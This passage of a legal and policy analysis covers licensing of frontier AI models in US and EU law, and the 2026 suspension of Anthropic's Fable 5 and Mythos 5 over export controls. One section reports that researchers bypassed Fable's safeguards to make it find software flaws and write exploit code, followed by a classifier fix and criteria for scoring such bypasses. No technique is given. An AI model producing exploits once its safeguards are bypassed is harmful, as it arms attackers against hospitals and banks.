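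A law that covered only future models would be easier to defend. Property rights come from existing law, not the Constitution, so Congress could try to declare that any model trained after a certain date is trust property from the start. Developers would answer, citing *Horne*, that the government cannot demand the product of their work as a condition of entering an ordinary business. The outcome is hard to predict, but developers would have had notice before they spent money on training.

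### Is a model protected speech?

Developers could argue that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers software. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, as well as text that people produce with a model. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, because weights give instructions to a machine and nobody reads them to learn another person's ideas.

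The best-known case concerned Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed a government licence to publish his encryption program. In 1999 an appeals court ruled two to one that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, could be expression, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling is not binding. The majority expressed no opinion on object code, though Mark and Scher, who compare model weights to it, say that the judges refused to protect it.

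Other decisions give the comparison more support. In 2000 a federal appeals court found that a program that gave traders buy and sell signals was not protected speech, because customers were meant to follow it mechanically. The next year the same court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that code can be expressive, but found that the order targeted what the program did. In 2015 a federal judge in Texas refused to stop the government from restricting files for 3D-printed guns.

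Mark and Scher's conclusion about weights is still less secure than it looks, because a rule can restrict speech by restricting the tools people use to speak. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink, though neither is speech. A developer could argue that a language model is more like a printing press than a DVD unlocker. It is also unsettled whether a model's answers are speech. In May 2025 a Florida judge declined to hold, at that stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot's output was speech.

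Requiring a licence to train a model would probably raise the fewest free-speech problems, because it would restrict how a developer uses its computers before the model has produced anything for people to read. A ban on publishing model weights would raise more, especially for academics who want to study them.

### What courts require of prior approval

If licensing does restrict speech, courts will want protection against censorship. Maryland once required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors, and the Supreme Court struck down the procedure in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Mark and Scher derive four safeguards from this and later cases: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal.

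The fourth safeguard conflicts with the usual design of a licence, under which the developer must prove that its model is safe. Mark and Scher want both the safeguard and that requirement. A later case, about Dallas's licences for sexually oriented businesses, suggests a way to reconcile them. The Supreme Court's lead opinion in 1990 required prompt decisions and court review, but it did not make the city carry the burden of proof in court, because the city was licensing businesses rather than judging individual films. An AI regulator would be in a similar position if it tested a model for dangerous capabilities and ignored the views expressed in its output.

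The distinction is difficult to apply to a model that writes instructions for a pathogen, because officials have to examine the words. If a court decided that the rule targeted content, the government would have to show that the rule served a compelling interest and restricted little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution. The case shows that judges may accept a risk of future harm as a reason to restrict speech. But it concerned help given directly to named groups, whereas a developer that publishes weights gives them to everyone. The government would need convincing test results, and Mark and Scher accept that some judges may find loss of control too abstract.

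A ban on publishing AI research would face a much stricter test. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, some justices would have required proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A judge did stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar information.

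Public-trust conditions could be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than safety tests if they governed what a model says. In *Red Lion*, the Supreme Court let the government require broadcasters to air replies because frequencies were scarce. Five years later, the Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates. A developer does not need a public frequency, so a duty to give balanced answers would probably be struck down too. A duty to sell computing time to universities would raise fewer free-speech concerns.

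Even factual reports can be challenged as compelled speech. California argues that its training-data law regulates "classic commercial speech", which gets less protection, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Nathan and colleagues report that the trial judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point but did not think it likely.

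### Fair procedure for withdrawing a licence

The Constitution requires due process before the government deprives anyone of property, and a licence can count as property. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a lecturer whose one-year contract had ended was not entitled to a hearing, because his contract gave him no right to another year. An applicant for a first AI licence might likewise have no right to a hearing. A developer that already had a licence it could keep as long as it met the conditions would have a much stronger claim to a hearing.

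The Supreme Court had applied this principle to driving licences the year before. After a child cycled into the car of Paul Bell, an uninsured clergyman, Georgia suspended his licence without considering whether he was at fault. The Court held that the state had to give him a hearing on whether he was likely to be liable before suspending it. An AI regulator would also have to give a developer a hearing before revoking its licence, except in an emergency.

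The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal agencies, also normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice of what it did wrong and a chance to comply before starting proceedings to suspend or revoke the licence. The exceptions are wilful breaches and cases in which public health, interest or safety requires faster action. A developer that misread a reporting rule would therefore get time to correct its mistake, but one that deliberately lied to inspectors might not.

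If a model posed an immediate danger, the regulator could suspend it and hold a hearing soon afterwards. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy rotten poultry without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue later if the inspectors were wrong. Suspending a model is less drastic than destroying it, so the case for acting first is stronger.

Mark and Scher suggest that licences should expire, so that developers do not gain an indefinite entitlement. This would help less than it seems, because under the Administrative Procedure Act a developer that applied for renewal on time could usually keep operating until the agency decided. A public trust could make renewal entirely discretionary, which would weaken the developer's due process claim. But that discretion would also make the law more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because officials could use it to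 punish a developer for its model's answers.

A developer could also ask a court to review the agency's decision. Judges would ask whether the agency followed the law, considered the important evidence and explained its decision sensibly, but they would not normally repeat the tests themselves. If the agency punished one developer for something it let others do, it would have to explain the difference. Fines may need a different procedure, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that people are entitled to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks to fine them for fraud.

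### Why Congress would have to pass a law

No existing statute clearly authorises a general licence for frontier AI. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to move electricity generation away from coal, because Congress had not clearly authorised so large a change. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies' readings. An agency that claimed a licensing power under an old law would probably lose under both decisions.

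LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* agrees that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation, but identifies existing laws that could provide some of the same controls. The Defense Production Act lets the president collect information from industry, and the Biden administration used it to make developers report on large models, under an order President Trump later revoked. The Act might also let the government direct scarce chips to companies that met safety conditions, although it has rarely used that power since the Cold War. Export controls can require a licence to send chips or unpublished software abroad, and in June 2026 the government used them against Anthropic. They generally do not cover software that anyone can already download.

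Congress could let the regulator set and revise details such as the compute threshold, because *Loper Bright* allows a statute to give an agency discretion. Congress must also give the agency some principle to follow, but courts have accepted broad ones. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the telephone subsidy fund against a claim that Congress had delegated too much power. Even a duty to license models in the public interest might meet this requirement, though it would be harder to defend under the First Amendment.

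The new regulator could still be too slow, because a leading model could be out of date by the time a rule or reporting form is approved. Mark and Scher estimate that White House review of an important rule can take 90 days before public comment and another 90 afterwards. With 60 days for comments, that makes 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. By their count, approval of a new reporting form can take 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268.

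Some proponents of licensing want Congress to exempt it from much of the usual rulemaking process. A complete exemption would be risky, because public comments can expose mistakes and courts expect clear standards when speech is involved. Congress could instead require public comment on the general rules but let the regulator apply them to each model by individual order. It could also allow temporary emergency rules that lapse unless the agency consults the public within a few months.

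### Property and business freedom in the European Union

EU law protects property and the freedom to conduct a business, but governments may place proportionate limits on both in the general interest. A government must pay fair compensation if it takes someone's property, but usually not if it only regulates how the property is used. The AI Act already lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, although developers don't need a licence to release one.

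The EU's highest court has been fairly generous to public-access rules. The broadcaster Sky Österreich had paid for exclusive rights to show Europa League football in Austria. EU law required Sky to let a rival use short extracts for news and to charge no more than the cost of providing access. In 2013 the court upheld the rule because the public's interest in news outweighed the burden on Sky. It also rejected Sky's property claim, because the rule already existed when Sky bought the rights. A duty to give researchers cheap access to a model might survive on similar grounds, but the ruling covered extracts of up to 90 seconds and would not justify taking the whole broadcast.

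## What have governments' existing controls on AI releases shown?

The United States has no licensing law for AI models, but in the summer of 2026 federal officials forced two of Anthropic's models offline and got OpenAI to delay a model's public release. Officials therefore already have some of the power that critics of licensing fear, and developers have few of the protections a licensing statute would normally include.

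### A voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump responded on June 2 with *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which told security agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying, would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom officials would help choose.

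The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. But this limits only the order's own scheme, so officials could still use powers Congress had given them in other laws, and did so ten days later. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if a review took longer than 30 days.

Senator Josh Hawley supported the executive order but wanted Congress to make its reviews mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part.

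### Eighteen days offline

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only selected partners working on cyber defence could use it.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required the company to get a licence before making either model available to any "foreign person", wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

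Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this result, and outsiders can't easily check it against the government's evidence, because the government's letter contained none. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer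 Fane.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The arrangement therefore resembled a conditional licence, because Anthropic could sell its models only while it met conditions, and the government could withdraw permission.

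### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, while Fable was still offline, but let only about 20 companies use it, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said the government had asked it to start with a small group, and that it had told officials who was in it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

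A week later, CNBC reported that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts could be accurate, because officials can influence who gets a model first without formally approving its release.

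Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that month that no other department had reviewed the June 12 letter and that the law did not require them to. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026), an answer that made it hard for a developer to treat coming forward for review as optional.

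### An unpublished framework and a public promise

By early August the White House had drawn up its framework for reviewing models. It showed the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a few others but did not plan to publish it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). On September 9 a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

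On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, made their next commitments in a public, voluntary accord with the White House. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, give an internal team the authority to run those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. The companies choose their own auditors. If a company breaks its promises, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish it for deceiving the public.

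CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the White House announced the first deadlines on December 3. The companies agreed to form their teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. It is too early to tell whether the accord will change how they behave.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord but warned that even one company breaking its promises could endanger the public. On November 30 he asked Congress for mandatory testing and a legal power to block training or release when a model's abilities outgrow its safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones, though Anthropic itself plans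 to try a wait of only 14 days. A company that waits much longer than its rivals may fall behind, which is a good reason to impose such rules on all of them by law.

The accord left the government with the powers it used in June. According to a later Cato Institute article, Emil Michael, the vice-chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

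### Was the June order lawful?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department often sends such letters to chip makers about particular Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

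Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting a model. Under American rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. But Fable's customers never saw its weights, and officials said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The rule on exports inside the country also excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

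The government's best reply is that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The government also has a stronger case for restricting foreign employees who handle the model's weights. The order's legal basis is therefore uncertain, though a court might accept it.

Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing. Another company, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order on June 23, a week before the government lifted it. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger usually has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

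### The case for acting first

Kessler told Congress that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risk. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the reported weakness (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable used the same underlying model. If criminals had unlocked those abilities, they could have attacked hospitals or banks long before Congress passed a law. A developer can recover from a short suspension more easily than a hospital can from losing its patients' records. Officials learned of a possible bypass three days after the launch, and they had a reasonable case for stopping the model while they investigated.

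That case weakened once Anthropic's tests suggested that older models could do the same things, because an attacker could use one of those instead. But training and testing a new safeguard takes time, so some of the 18 days may have been well spent.

Export controls were poorly suited to the danger. Even if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital's security team lost access. Urgency also does not explain why the White House kept its framework secret in August, two months after the order.

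### Why critics call it licensing

Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, published in an Indian policy newsletter, explains how a voluntary scheme can become compulsory. The test is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. Officials also help choose who gets early access, so taking part can give a developer an advantage over competitors. A developer could still refuse, but it would know what had happened to Anthropic.

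Dean Ball, who proposed the voluntary certification scheme described earlier, worked on AI policy in Trump's White House. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which he says does not represent OpenAI's views, he calls the system "de facto" licensing and objects mainly to the lack of a standard. He argued in late June that officials would refuse every request because they did not know what would make them comfortable with a broad release. They cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks, so his prediction was too pessimistic, but they published no standard that the next developer could follow.

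Ball also points out that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a delay as long as GPT-5.6's uses up a tenth of it. He adds that developers improve their safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use a model, which they can't do if only a few companies have access.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress worries most about favouritism. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. Officials could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical, but without published criteria it would be hard to show that such a decision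 was improper.

The Cato Institute objects that officials need not meet any stated criteria, publish their reasons or allow an appeal. It fears that a president could use this power against a chatbot he considered "woke". Legion's lawsuit shows that, contrary to Cato's claim, a company has some way to get the courts to examine the government's action, but it will find the decision much harder to challenge if it doesn't know why it lost permission.

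These critics want different remedies. The Center for American Progress would give the president temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule him. The Cato Institute prefers industry promises and dislikes government licensing, even of auditors. Ball wants clear rules soon and compares AI developers to cryptocurrency companies that came to prefer regulation to unpredictable enforcement.

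### Powers in China, Europe and the American states

China's controls come closest to licensing. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register with regulators. Regulators can order a company that seriously breaks the rules to suspend its service. The rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

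A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets unusually precise criteria. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. But the forbidden subjects include challenges to the political system. Published criteria make a regulator more predictable but don't prevent censorship if the criteria are political.

The European Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models, including the power of recall, only since August 2, 2026. It can also test a model itself. The developer has a right to respond and can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts. These powers apply to models on the European market, so the Commission could not stop a company in California from using a model in-house.

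American states have not gone as far. California and New York require developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, though New York's law takes effect only in January 2027. Illinois lawmakers have also approved mandatory outside audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that a California bill vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but none of the newer bills in these states includes this duty. State officials can fine developers that break these laws but cannot use the laws to block a release.

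| Government | Approval before release? | Power to stop a model | Who can overrule officials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, for most public chatbots | Regulators can suspend the service | Courts, which are not independent of the ruling party |
| European Union | No | The Commission can have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled | EU courts |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | None under these laws | Courts, for fines |
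| US federal government | Officially no, but OpenAI waited for clearance | Export controls, on uncertain legal grounds | Courts, on limited grounds |

### Does licensing give governments too much power?

The June episode gives critics of licensing good reason to fear political abuse. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, when the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it raised concerns about the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But retaliation can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also had to delay its model, despite having signed its own contract with the Pentagon. Officials did not publish their evidence, so outsiders can't tell how much they acted for security reasons and how much for political ones.

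Congress cannot prevent such abuse by declining to pass a licensing law, because the administration acted without one. Yet a licensing law could make officials stronger by giving them clear authority where they now rely on a doubtful reading of export law. Whether developers ended up better protected would depend on the law's safeguards.

Time limits would have helped only if they were short. The FRONTIER Act would allow a first suspension of 45 days, which is longer than Fable was offline. ARI's proposed 72-hour limit would have required the government to go to court by June 15 to keep Fable offline. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests letting a developer release its model when the time for review runs out, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and state their reasons. This would protect developers from a slow regulator but, like any automatic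 deadline, could allow a model to be released because the regulator lacked the staff to finish its review in time.

Review by a judge would probably have made the most difference to Anthropic. The company says that officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow weakness, and a court would have asked for more. But judges often defer to the government on national security, and requiring their approval before any shutdown could waste vital hours. A brief emergency power followed by a court hearing would avoid most of that delay.

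Published criteria would have helped the court decide. Anthropic has proposed scoring any method of bypassing a model's safeguards on four questions:

- How much more can an attacker do with it than with existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How easily can someone turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find it?

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's method would have scored very low on the first question. Officials could publish criteria like these without revealing their classified tests. De Mooy notes that the government has long published which encryption strengths and computer speeds its export rules cover, while it keeps its assessment methods secret.

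An independent agency might have kept the decision further from the president's dispute with Anthropic, although the ABC case shows that a commission doesn't guarantee such distance. The court that protected ABC took nearly seven months to do so.

None of these safeguards would have helped OpenAI much, because it agreed to a request and never received an order. Congress could require officials to record and publish every request to delay a model, along with their reasons, but officials could still make unrecorded threats by phone.

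A careful licensing law would also fail if officials could avoid it by sending another export-control letter. The Center for American Progress would therefore apply its safeguards to any restriction on an AI model, whatever law the government used to impose it.

### Would a public trust restrain officials?

A public trust could restrain officials in some ways. A trustee normally has to treat beneficiaries fairly, so the government would have to explain why about 20 companies could use GPT-5.6 in June and a rural hospital could not. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations that had early access to new models by August, but nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. If residents could sue to enforce the trust, they would not have to rely on a developer that preferred to negotiate.

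A trustee also should not use its position for its own benefit. The executive order gives security agencies a chance to study new models before almost anyone else, and the government wants to use such models for national security work. A court enforcing a trust could ask whether officials had delayed a public release to keep that advantage.

But a trust would give officials more reasons to intervene. In June they had to claim that Fable was dangerous, whereas a trustee could reject even a safe model. As part of its ordinary duties, it could also choose who got early access, which would make the favouritism that critics fear harder to prove.

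A public trust would probably strengthen officials more than it restrained them. Congress could require fair access without creating a trust by making officials publish their criteria for choosing early users and letting rejected applicants appeal.
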